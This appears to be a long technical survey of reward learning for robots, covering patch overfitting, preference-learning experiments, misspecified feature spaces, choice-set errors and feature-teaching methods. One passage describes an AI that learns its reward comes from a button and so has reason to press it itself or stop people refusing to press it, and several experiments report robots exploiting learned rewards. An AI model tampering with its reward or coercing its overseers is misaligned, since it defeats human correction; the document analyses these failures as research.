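Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owners add a patch, "don't break any white vases". The robot then breaks a blue one, so they add another patch, and the same thing happens with vases of other colours. The robot would do better to work out what the patches have in common and stop breaking vases. Even the first patch requires some generalisation, because a white vase looks different in another room or another light.

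Armstrong also hopes an AI could generalise much more widely, inferring "don't imprison small children" from "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey human orders when the human is drunk". He leaves open whether any list of patches could achieve that, and whether the AI might just learn to manipulate the person who writes them.

A robot whose reward is a weighted sum of features may already partly generalise from a correction. Suppose its features count broken white vases, broken blue vases and broken vases of any colour, and all three weights start at zero. A correction that saves one white vase has $\Delta\phi = (-1, 0, -1)$, so the coffee arm's update rule, with step size $\alpha$, gives weights of $(-\alpha, 0, -\alpha)$. Breaking another white vase now lowers the reward by $2\alpha$, and breaking a blue one lowers it by $\alpha$. Without the third feature,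 breaking a blue vase would not change the reward, and with only the third feature, breaking a vase of either colour would lower it by the same amount. The designer's choice of features therefore determines in advance how far the correction generalises.

In a later post, *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) describes the failure as overfitting to the patches. He compares it to an image classifier that recognises a dog only if the image is nearly identical to the dog photos in its training set. He proposes replacing the instruction "avoid X" with the information "I am telling you to avoid X", which is evidence about what else the speaker would want the machine to avoid.

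He illustrates this with a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag, losing 1 point per turn and 100 if it runs over a baby. With only those penalties, it avoids the baby but crushes vases. Suppose the robot then infers from labelled examples that people value about one in six kinds of object, each a tenth as much as the baby. In a grid of objects that nobody has told it anything about, its best route takes nine turns and runs over two of them, for an expected loss of $9 + 10 \times \tfrac{2}{6} \approx 12.3$ points.

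The robot can also learn that people underestimate. If its owners raise their estimate from one in twelve to one in nine and then to one in six, each time after it has crushed too much, it can extrapolate to one in three and take a route that risks only one object. Wei Dai asked in the comments how this would work if people had left out a value entirely, so the robot was certain that value didn't matter. Armstrong replied that the more general part of the proposal was aspirational and underdeveloped.

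Commenters on the first post objected to the vase example. One argued that a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break blue ones. Another pointed out that neural networks can memorise but tend to find fairly smooth and simple functions first, and that "avoid vases except the blue ones" is more complicated than "avoid vases".

Made-up numbers can illustrate this objection. Suppose it takes 5 bits to write "vase" and 3 more for each colour, and the learner's prior halves the probability of a rule for every extra bit. The rule "vases" then starts out 8 times as probable as "white vases" and 512 times as probable as "white, blue or red vases". If the owners correct the robot for breaking a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one, "white vases" explains only the first correction. The rule listing all three colours explains every correction,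 but it started out far less probable than "vases", so a learner with this prior wouldn't behave like the robot in the story.

### When the simplest explanation is the unwanted one

The objection works for vases because the unwanted rule is the more complicated one. A commenter on the same post replied that the objection "fails terribly" when the unwanted rule is simpler. Suppose people reward an AI by pressing a button. The data fit both "reward comes from doing what these people want" and "reward comes from the button being pressed", and the second rule is much shorter. An AI that adopts the second rule has a reason to press the button itself, or to stop people from refusing to press it. Armstrong answered that he no longer really agreed with his old post, without saying which parts.

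A system might not adopt the button hypothesis in every set-up. The forum post *Reward button alignment* discusses how a developer could produce such a motivation on purpose. It recommends letting the AI see the button being pressed, perhaps through a video feed, so that the reward reliably comes right after something the AI perceives. It also recommends keeping other sources of reward, such as curiosity, weaker than the button. If the AI couldn't perceive the button at all, the button hypothesis, though short, would presumably be harder to learn.

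Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a more general version of the problem. People are not perfectly rational, so a learner has to infer both a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, the procedure that turns the person's reward into behaviour. Any pair that produces the observed behaviour fits the data. Suppose someone always pushes the cup away from her laptop. She may want the laptop dry and be good at getting what she wants, which is the pair $(p, R)$. She may instead want it soaked and always act against that goal, which is the pair $(-p, -R)$. Or she may want nothing and push the cup out of habit.

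Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the odd ones. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. The habit explanation is likely to be simpler than the sensible one, because it contains little beyond a description of the behaviour, while an account of someone's real preferences and biases needs a lot of detail. Armstrong and Mindermann call parts of their argument semi-formal, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe the hypotheses. The sensible pair would be the simplest in a language that had a one-character name for it.

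This result doesn't apply to the coffee arm because its designer assumed that people are Boltzmann-rational with a positive $\beta$, which excludes both the saboteur and the creature of habit. Observation didn't establish that assumption, and a simplicity prior wouldn't have either.

### Learned rewards that pass the test and fail the task

Most of the above is argument and invented examples. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the main early experiments. The experiments used comparisons of pairs of trajectories instead of corrections, and a program answered each comparison using a known "true" reward. To get both good and bad trajectories, the researchers made an expert controller act at random part of the time. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from the comparisons, trained a simulated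 robot on that reward for a million steps, and scored the robot with the true reward.

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, an arm spoons food into a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. These are the results with 52,326 comparisons, averaged over three runs:

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons | True return after training on the learned reward | True return after training on the true reward | Success rate, learned and true reward |
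|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% and 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% and 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% and 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gives the failing robot a higher score than the successful one (277 to 124 in Feeding), so bad training of the robots doesn't explain the gap.

The Feeding robot moved the spoon towards the mouth and then past it, behind the person's head. Nearly all the training trajectories had approached the face from the front, where the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position shrink together. The network had learned to reward a smaller signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Speed happened to correlate slightly with reward in the data, so the network gave it a small positive weight, and spinning made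 the speed enormous. Yet the same network correctly ranked an arm that only folded up below one that reached the target.

More data helped in Feeding, where the success rate rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. It did little for Reacher or Itch Scratching. In a fourth task, a running simulation called HalfCheetah, the reward learned from the larger data sets no longer preferred the worse runner, and the remaining failure was in the robot's training. The researchers think the learned reward improved because the true reward is simple and depends almost entirely on forward speed.

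The networks overfitted in the broader sense used here for corrections, although Tien and colleagues point out that the networks did not overfit in the usual sense, since accuracy was about the same on training and held-out comparisons.

The researchers then varied the set-up:

- **Irrelevant features.** Reacher's true reward doesn't depend on joint angles or joint speeds. Removing such inputs from the learned reward improved the robot's behaviour almost in proportion to the number removed. It didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading feature was one that the true reward also used.
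- **Noise.** When a simulated Boltzmann-rational user got fewer than 3% of the comparisons wrong, held-out accuracy stayed high but behaviour became much worse. A reward with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5% that had learned from less data.
- **Unobserved causes.** When the Feeding reward couldn't include anything about the food itself, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same limited view that trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, so it could see enough to feed someone, but the learner couldn't see enough to infer what feeding was for.

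They also tried their own fix, a penalty for behaviour unlike the training data, but performance got even worse. The penalty came from another trained network, which the robot could also exploit. This result is close to what one would expect from the Arbital article, though a single preliminary attempt doesn't show that such penalties can't work.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds that deliberately include spurious correlations. "Offline" means the trajectories come from a data set fixed in advance. In one task, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Good trajectories end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water correlates with success, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In another task, the agent has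 to fetch a key, and most keys in the training data are yellow.

Ordinary preference learning sometimes found the real goal and sometimes the coincidence, depending on the random seed, because the data fit both. In a version of the water task with lava in the way, its average return was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five runs. A method that picked the most informative trajectories and sorted them into a full ranking averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. Its lead was smaller on some tasks, every method did poorly on one of them, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

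In later work, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, that learned rewards often depend on features that merely accompany the preferred trajectories, and fail when that correlation disappears or reverses. They paired people's preferences with reasons, such as "avoids collisions", and used each reason to identify which aspects of a trajectory should count. Reward accuracy under changed conditions was up to 1.5 times that of other methods, and performance on new tasks was up to twice as high. Reward models for language models have similar weaknesses. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, list response length and sycophancy among the cues these models wrongly rely on.

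### What a held-out test measures

*Regret* is the true reward a robot gives up by not choosing the best available behaviour. Fluri and colleagues (2024) state the problem in the title of their paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. A simplified version of the problem, with a finite list of options, shows when low error is enough.

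Let $D(x)$ be the probability that option $x$ turns up in the test data, and let $\varepsilon = \sum_x D(x)\,|\hat r(x) - r(x)|$ be the average error of the learned reward $\hat r$, measured on the same scale as the true reward $r$. The robot picks $\hat x$, which has the highest learned reward, while the best option is really $x^*$. Since $\hat r(\hat x) \ge \hat r(x^*)$,

$$r(x^*) - r(\hat x) \;\le\; |\hat r(x^*) - r(x^*)| + |\hat r(\hat x) - r(\hat x)| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\min\{D(x^*),\, D(\hat x)\}}.$$

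A low average error guarantees low regret if the data cover both options well. The guarantee weakens as either option becomes rarer in the data, and disappears if the data never include it.

Suppose the coffee arm can take a wide path worth 1, a middle path worth 0, or a path across the person's lap worth −9. The learned reward scores the first two correctly but gives the third a 2. The test data consist of 50% wide paths, 49.9% middle paths and 0.1% lap paths. The average error is $0.001 \times 11 = 0.011$, and the learned reward ranks 99.6% of pairs of different paths correctly. The robot still takes the lap path, because it has the highest learned reward, and its regret is 10. If a third of the test data had been lap paths, an average error of 0.011 would have guaranteed a regret of at most 0.033.

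The size of a test set can be misleading too. Tien and colleagues tested their rewards on 1,770 comparisons, which were all the pairs they could form from 60 trajectories. If one trajectory in a thousand crosses the lap, 94% of such test sets won't contain an example. Someone with three pushes from one kitchen table has a much weaker test. She can hold one push back and check that the other two predict it, but all three come from the same table, where the same features change together.

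A good score on a held-out test is still evidence that the learner hasn't merely memorised its data, and that its reward ranks behaviour similar to the test behaviour roughly as the person would. Even on such behaviour, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that high average accuracy can coexist with systematic failure for a minority of the people who gave the preferences. Accuracy also doesn't determine how well a robot will learn from a reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward can rank every option correctly and still train a system extremely slowly, if the options the system tends to try have scores that are too close together. This failure doesn't require any wrong ranking, so it is a different problem from the path across the lap.

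A more direct test is to let the robot optimise its reward and watch what it does. Tien and colleagues could easily evaluate the result because they had the true reward. A robot's owner doesn't have that, but she can watch the robot. Her corrections have an advantage over comparisons collected in advance because she makes them in response to behaviour the robot has already optimised. If the arm folded up and spun, she would correct it within seconds. The robot then plans again with a changed reward, and the new plan may exploit some other error. If she finds nothing to correct in the new plan, she has still checked only that plan, in one room, with the options the robot had that day.

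## What happens when people care about something the learner cannot represent?

The owner of a coffee-carrying robot arm can push it whenever she objects to its plan, but the robot may still learn nothing useful if it has no feature for what bothers her. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an arm carries a cup too close to a person, and she pushes it away. The robot has a feature for the cup's height above the table but none for its distance from people. Her push also lowers the arm slightly, so the robot infers that she wants the cup nearer the table.

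The update rule from the earlier sections does this automatically. If the push moves the cup 20 cm away from her and 3 cm down, $\Delta\phi$ has an entry for the 3 cm but none for the 20 cm. Adding $\alpha\,\Delta\phi$ to the weights therefore changes only the weight on height. The arm then travels lower but just as close to her as before. She will probably push it again, and the weight on height will change again.

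Keeping the full posterior doesn't solve this. Bayes' rule gives each candidate reward $w_j$ the probability

$$P(w_j \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid w_j)\,P(w_j)}{\sum_k P(c \mid w_k)\,P(w_k)},$$

where $c$ is the correction. Take two candidates with equal priors. If they give the correction probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, their posterior probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. If they give it 0.002 and 0.001, the posterior is exactly the same. The denominator is 0.6 in the first case and 0.0015 in the second, so it does show how badly the whole list fits, but dividing by it throws that information away. With more corrections of this kind, the posterior concentrates on the least bad candidate and the robot becomes certain of a wrong reward. Even the robot that Losey and O'Malley designed to track its uncertainty is only uncertain about the weights on its features, and never about whether it has the right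 features.

### Inferring β together with the reward

Bobu and her co-workers start by observing that a sideways push is an inefficient way to lower a robot's arm. If the person had wanted the cup lower, she could have pushed straight down with less effort. When a push is inefficient under every reward the robot can represent, the person probably cares about something the robot cannot represent.

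The rationality coefficient $\beta$ already measures how clumsy people's input is, but designers usually fix it in advance. The remedy is to treat it as unknown and infer it together with the reward:

$$P(w, \beta \mid c) \;\propto\; P(c \mid w, \beta)\,P(w, \beta).$$

A low $\beta$ makes all pushes almost equally likely, so it fits best when no $w$ explains the push. If the most probable $\beta$ is low for every $w$, the robot can infer that its reward function cannot account for the correction. This works only if the overall size of $w$ is fixed, because doubling $w$ and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged.

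The robot also has to compare the push with other pushes the person could have given. If it makes only the weaker assumption that she improved on its plan, any single push that changes a feature is perfectly explained by a $w$ that points in the same direction as $\Delta\phi$, and the robot has no reason to suspect that she cares about something it cannot represent.

The full calculation is too slow for an arm that has to respond while someone is pushing it, so the 2018 method approximates it. The robot first measures how the push $u$ changed its features. It then finds $u^*$, the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount, and computes

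$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of components in a push (seven for an arm with seven joints) and $\lambda$ sets how much people mind effort. In a simplified example without joints, only the downward part of a push changes the height. If someone pushes 1 unit down and 3 sideways, $\lVert u \rVert^2 = 10$. Pushing 1 unit straight down would have been enough, with $\lVert u \rVert^2 = 1$, so the difference is 9. If she pushes 1 unit down and only 0.2 sideways, the difference is 0.04, and $\hat\beta$ is 225 times as high.

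The robot next converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability $p$ that the correction was about something it has a feature for. It does this by comparing $\hat\beta$ with values from recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. Finally, it shrinks the update:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{new}} = \hat{w}_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, g\,\Delta\phi, \qquad g = \frac{p\,e^{\hat{w}_{\text{new}} \cdot \Delta\phi}}{p\,e^{\hat{w}_{\text{new}} \cdot \Delta\phi} + (1-p)\,q(\Delta\phi)}.$$

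The function $q$ is a bell curve that describes how much an unexplained push changes the features by accident. The new weights appear on both sides, so the robot solves the equation numerically. When $q(\Delta\phi)$ and the exponential are about equal, $g$ is about $p$, and a correction with a 10% chance of being explained changes the weights by a tenth of the usual amount. If $p = 1$, the rule is the ordinary one, and if $p = 0$ the weights stay where they were. (Other methods limit updates even when the robot thinks it understands the correction.)

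If the bell curve is extremely wide or extremely narrow, $q(\Delta\phi)$ is close to zero, $g$ is close to 1, and the robot goes back to learning from every push. The researchers calibrated the width by hand using the recorded pushes.

### Tests with people

For those recordings, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed robot arm once as it carried a cup. Each person tried to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body, or its angle. The arm didn't learn during these trials. The researchers later ran the calculation with different sets of features, so the same push could count as explained in one run and unexplained in another. The estimated $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher for explained pushes (p = 0.0017) and mostly close to zero for the others. The unexplained pushes still changed the robot's known features noticeably, which causes the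 ordinary rule to update incorrectly.

Twelve people then corrected the arm while it was learning. In two of the four tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Each person used both the ordinary rule and the new one, in random order and without knowing how they worked. The researchers showed participants the trajectory to teach, so that everyone had the same preference.

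| | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret (distance between the features of the actual and desired paths) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| How far the weights wandered during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.158) | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

With only 12 participants, the left column is weak evidence that estimating $\beta$ does no harm when the robot has the right features. The text reports significance tests, but the size of the improvement appears only in graphs. Participants reported significantly less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate the robot significantly higher on doing the task the way they wanted or on understanding how they wanted it done. This makes sense, because the method only reduces learning. A robot without a feature for the cup's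 angle stops learning false preferences about height, but it still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

### When a wrong feature explains the push

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to demonstrations. Because the robot did not have to respond in real time, it could come close to the full calculation, using 19 candidate rewards, nine values of $\beta$ and 1,500 sampled trajectories. Twelve people guided the robot's arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, down to the table. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop.

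The method worked as intended in two cases. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high $\beta$ and the right reward. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, $\beta$ was very low and the posterior was spread almost evenly over all 19 rewards.

The researchers then changed the starting position and again asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies. Some people moved it along a path that happened to avoid the laptop too, and from such a demonstration the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Others moved it more directly past their bodies and ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence was correctly low. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence stayed low, although it slightly favored the explanation that people cared about the laptop.

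This is the laptop-and-person problem again, except that the robot can no longer represent the right reward. In the earlier example, one push that changed only the distance to the person was evidence for the right reward. Here, a demonstration that separates distance to the person from distance to the laptop can only make the robot less confident.

The robot may also have low confidence when it can represent what people care about. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually. The robot's height feature added up the height at every point on the path, so the best demonstration would have been to lower the cup to the table at once and slide it along. Each demonstration therefore looked poor on its own, and the robot needed all 12 to find the right reward with reasonable confidence.

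### Too few features and too many

Adding features to cover everything anyone might care about can make it harder for the robot to notice one that is still missing. With a rich enough set of rewards, the robot can explain almost any single input, which Bobu and colleagues call perhaps their biggest limitation. It then mistakes a missing feature for slight noise, and notices the problem only after much more varied input.

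Suppose a robot is accidentally bumped in random directions, and it treats a bump as explained if it lies within 20 degrees of the direction that raises or lowers some feature fastest. Each feature then explains about 6% of bumps. If the features' directions are unrelated, three features explain about 17% of bumps and thirty explain about 84%, so a robot with thirty features would infer a preference from most accidental bumps.

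Collecting more corrections helps slowly. A reward can fit as many independent corrections as it has features, so a robot with thirty features can't find a contradiction before the thirty-first correction, unless it also considers how much effort the pushes took. The extra features also give it more ways to be wrong in a new environment, as the irrelevant inputs did in Tien and colleagues' Reacher task.

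A robot with too few features changes the wrong weights, and one with too many overfits. Estimating $\beta$ reduces the damage from having too few features, but becomes less reliable as the designer adds more. It is probably most useful for a robot with a short list of clearly distinct features, like the ones in these experiments.

### A wrong idea of what the person could have done

A low $\hat\beta$ doesn't always mean a feature is missing. The formula compares the actual push with the smallest one that would have had the same effect, which assumes the person could have given the smaller push. But she may have been sitting in an awkward place, or the arm may have been stiff in that direction. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

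Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study one such error, in which the robot is wrong about the options the person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shelf also has a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but she doesn't notice it because its packaging is so dull. The robot assumes she saw both and concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

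Suppose, for illustration, that the robot starts with a 90% probability that she prefers the cheap pack and a 10% probability that she prefers the flashy one. The pack she prefers is worth one unit more to her, and $\beta = 2$. If she had seen both packs, she would buy the flashy one with probability $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$ when she prefers the cheap one and $\sigma(2) = 0.881$ when she prefers the flashy one. The robot assumes she saw both, so after one purchase of the flashy pack it raises the probability that she prefers that pack from 10% to 45%. After two purchases the probability is 86%, and after three it is 98%. But she saw only the flashy pack and would have bought it whatever she preferred, so her purchases are no evidence of her preference and the probability should have stayed at 10%.

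Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in small grid worlds, where a simulated person demonstrates a path and the robot infers how she feels about lava and extra steps. In one world, she considers only paths that end at the goal, so she demonstrates a long path that crosses lava. The robot assumes that she also considered and rejected a path that avoids the lava but doesn't end at the goal. The reward it inferred led to behaviour that scored 0.666 lower on the true reward than its behaviour would have if it had known her real options.

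They also generated random lists of options, with 24 cases for each type of mistake. The median loss was zero for every type, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. When both lists included the best option, a robot that assumed too few options was usually overconfident, and one that assumed too many was underconfident. On average these two errors cancelled exactly, because swapping the two lists turns one into the other.

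The loss was largest, averaging 2.06 and reaching 24.7, when the person's list lacked the best option and the person's and robot's lists each contained something the other lacked. In one such case, the person had two poor paths and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that path and some shorter ones with even less lava. Her choice was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that she preferred lava and longer paths.

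Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming too many options, since that makes the worst case less likely. This may be good advice on average, but it wouldn't have helped in the peanut or goal examples. In both, the robot's list already included everything the person considered, and the extra option misled it. Their experiments also used demonstrations in simple worlds and didn't test physical corrections to a robot arm.

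### Teaching the robot a new feature

Shrinking an update helps keep the robot from learning the wrong thing, but the person still doesn't get what she wanted. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), when $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature separately, before it learns how much she cares about it.

She does this with *feature traces*. To teach distance from a laptop, she places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. Along each trace the feature should fall steadily, from about 1 at the start to about 0 at the end. The robot trains a small neural network to give earlier points on a trace higher values than later ones, with some allowance for mistakes. It also trains the network to give similar values across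 all the starting points, and across all the end points.

This method produces many comparisons from a few motions. A trace of 39 points, the average length in the experiments, contains 741 pairs of points. Ten such traces give 7,410 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs of starting points or end points that should match. These 7,500 comparisons are far from independent, and if all ten traces leave the laptop in the same direction, the robot will have to extrapolate to other directions.

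After training, the robot adds the feature to its reward with a weight of zero. It then returns to the push it couldn't explain and updates the weight in the usual way.

In tests on a real robot arm, people who knew the method taught one unknown feature in each of three tasks: distance from a laptop, from the table or from a person. The comparison method used demonstrations of the whole task to train a neural network given the known features. The reward learned with feature traces was closer to the true reward for every amount of data tested (p < 0.0001). Ten traces also led to better trajectories than ten demonstrations across 100 pairs of start and goal positions (p = 0.0001). As in the earlier study, the size of these gains appears only in graphs.

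Another 12 people, all with technical backgrounds, taught the same three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features were far better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than the experts' (p = 0.096). Rewards using these features also beat the comparison method, even though that method had expert demonstrations from the real arm.

Unlike an ordinary owner, participants had researchers telling them which feature to teach, so it remains unclear whether people could teach a feature they had only vaguely noticed. Something like comfort may be too abstract to teach by moving a robot's arm. The researchers also had to know whether positions or orientations mattered for each feature and train on only those, because misleading correlations made it surprisingly difficult to use both. The robot asks for traces only if $\hat\beta$ is low, so it won't ask if a wrong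 feature happens to explain the push. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) avoids this last problem in a version for demonstrations by having the person teach every feature before the robot learns any reward.

### Editing the features in words

Moving an arm ten times is a slow way to say "laptop". *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a method that uses typed corrections to decide which features belong in the reward. Demonstrations still set the weights. The experiments used GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, to make three kinds of edit in a fixed order:

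1. **Add.** The model judges whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new one and writes code to compute it.
2. **Generalise.** It infers the purpose of the correction and broadens features to match, for instance from distance to the laptop to distance to electronic devices.
3. **Mask.** It considers each feature in turn and removes those that seem irrelevant.

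Masking matters for the trade-off between too few features and too many, because a robot that only adds features ends up with a long list. The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE, an earlier method that only adds them, with a method that starts from an exhaustive list and only removes them, and with a single request for a complete new list. In the first experiment, a simulated agent crossed a small grid after a correction such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The table shows the average reward for four of the seven situations, on a scale from 0 (the worst path) to 1 (the best):

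| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a broader feature | Needs one removed | Needs all three edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Adding only (ALGAE) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Removing only | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One request for a new list | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

A second experiment gave a simulated arm sequences of five corrections. In the coffee task, the user first tells the robot by mistake to go near a bowl, which adds an irrelevant feature. Then a laptop appears on the table, and the user asks the robot to avoid it. FLEX recovered the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well as the objects changed, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

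Twelve participants, five of them new to robots, then typed five corrections for each of three methods while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on doing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. The difference between FLEX and the method that only removes features was significant for understanding intent (p = 0.031) but not for avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.074). The researchers also combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

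The individual edits fail more often than you would expect from the reward scores. In 105 trials of each, adding went wrong 8.6% of the time, generalising 5.7% and masking 3.8%. If these errors were independent, all three edits would be right for 83% of corrections, and five corrections in a row would all be right only 39% of the time. Some errors do little harm and later corrections can repair others, which may be why the scores stay high. But masking could remove a feature that matters to the person just because she has never mentioned it.

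The simulated tasks suit a language model because most people would keep coffee away from electronics, and the scene descriptions already labelled the laptop and phone as electronic. The researchers expect FLEX to do worse with personal or counterintuitive preferences. FLEX also uses words only to choose features. If someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop" to a robot that already has a laptop feature, the robot ignores the request for more distance, and the person has to demonstrate it.

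## Can the learner find out which preferences it was never taught?

Suppose a robot arm that carries coffee has a feature for the cup's distance from people, and its owner has shown it ten times how to carry the cup. The cup passed 20 cm from her face in some demonstrations and 80 cm in others. She may not mind how close it comes, or she may mind a lot but have been concentrating on keeping the cup level.

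With the separate rationality coefficient that Merker and colleagues give each feature, the probability of a demonstrated trajectory is

$$P(\xi \mid w, \beta) \;\propto\; \exp\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\Bigr).$$

Each weight appears only multiplied by its coefficient, so indifference ($w_i = 0$) and inattention ($\beta_i = 0$) give the same likelihood, however many demonstrations she gives. Likewise, a weight of 1 with a coefficient of 1 fits exactly as well as a weight of 0.2 with a coefficient of 5, so a strong preference expressed carelessly looks like a mild one expressed carefully. Corrections have the same problem, because the probability of a push becomes $\sigma(\sum_i \beta_i w_i \Delta\phi_i)$.

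Most learners use a single $\beta$, which assumes that people take equal care over everything. Under that assumption, a distance that varies freely must have a weight near zero, so the robot concludes that she doesn't mind how close it comes. With hot coffee, this is worse than the opposite mistake, because coming too close may burn her, while keeping away needlessly only makes her wait a little longer for her cup.

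Researchers who model consumer choices face the same ambiguity when someone seems to ignore a price or a delay. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) uses a flexible model to separate people who ignore an attribute from people who care about it only slightly. It finds that about 23% of the sample were insensitive to waiting time. Some earlier studies reported much higher rates, but other work reviewed in the paper found that many of those came from restrictive models. Even the 23% may be partly due to the model not allowing for people who enjoy waiting.

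Different data can remove the ambiguity. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) proves that, in its two models of shopping, an observer can work out how much attention a shopper gives each attribute and how she ranks the products on it. The observer needs to see choices that involve one attribute at a time. He can then infer her attention from how often she takes a lone product instead of leaving, and her ranking from which of two products she usually picks. The proof depends on the models being right, but it suggests that a robot could learn more by asking about one feature at a time.

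### Looking for what varies

The robot still has to decide which feature to ask about. Merker and colleagues' method, *Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying* (ASQ), relies on the fact that people tend to keep something fairly constant when they are trying to control it. If the owner always keeps the cup about 50 cm from the laptop, she is probably doing it on purpose. If the distance varies widely, she either doesn't care about it or wasn't paying attention to it.

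The robot first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. For each feature, it asks a language model (GPT-5.2 in the experiments) whether a typical person would expect trouble if the robot ignored it. This keeps the robot from asking about the fork and the marker on the table, whose distances vary because nobody cares about them. It also shortens the later calculation, since eight features have 256 possible subsets and four have 16.

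The robot then computes the variance of each remaining feature across the demonstrations. To have something to compare these variances with, the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible subset of the features. The simulations give two reference distributions for each feature, one for demonstrators who attended to it and one for those who didn't.

Each subset of features is a hypothesis about what the person neglected. For each hypothesis, the robot multiplies the probabilities of the observed variances and weights the result by a prior. It then keeps the most probable subset. Suppose the variance of the distance from people averages 1 among simulated demonstrators who attended to it and 4 among those who didn't. If the distances are normally distributed, ten demonstrations with a variance of 3 favour neglect by about 49 to 1. Three demonstrations with the same variance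 favour it by only 2.4 to 1, so the method has the least evidence when the person has given very little input.

The robot then names the subset it chose, for instance by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on this. It then fits one set of weights to all the data, using different rationality coefficients for the old and new demonstrations. For the old ones, it sets a low $\beta$ on the neglected features and a high $\beta$ on the rest. For the new ones it does the opposite, because it asked the person to focus on the neglected features.

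In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that ignored one or two features, then received up to five more. It usually recovered the reward faster than robots that asked about random features. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the robot had little room to improve, because trajectories that did well on the other three features also tended to do well on height.

The language model filters out some features before the robot can ask the owner about them, because it is prompted to answer "no" if it is unclear whether a feature would matter. Someone who can't stand coffee near her fruit bowl will probably never be asked about it, because most people wouldn't mind. The filter is a sensible way to save her time, but it limits the unusual preferences the robot can discover by asking to those that common sense would suggest.

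### A small gain with the right diagnosis

Twelve people took part in a study with a real robot arm carrying a mug. In one condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first carried out the trajectory its current reward function rated highest, so that people could see what was wrong. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two features in every condition, and the researchers measured how much the true reward of the robot's highest-rated trajectories changed.

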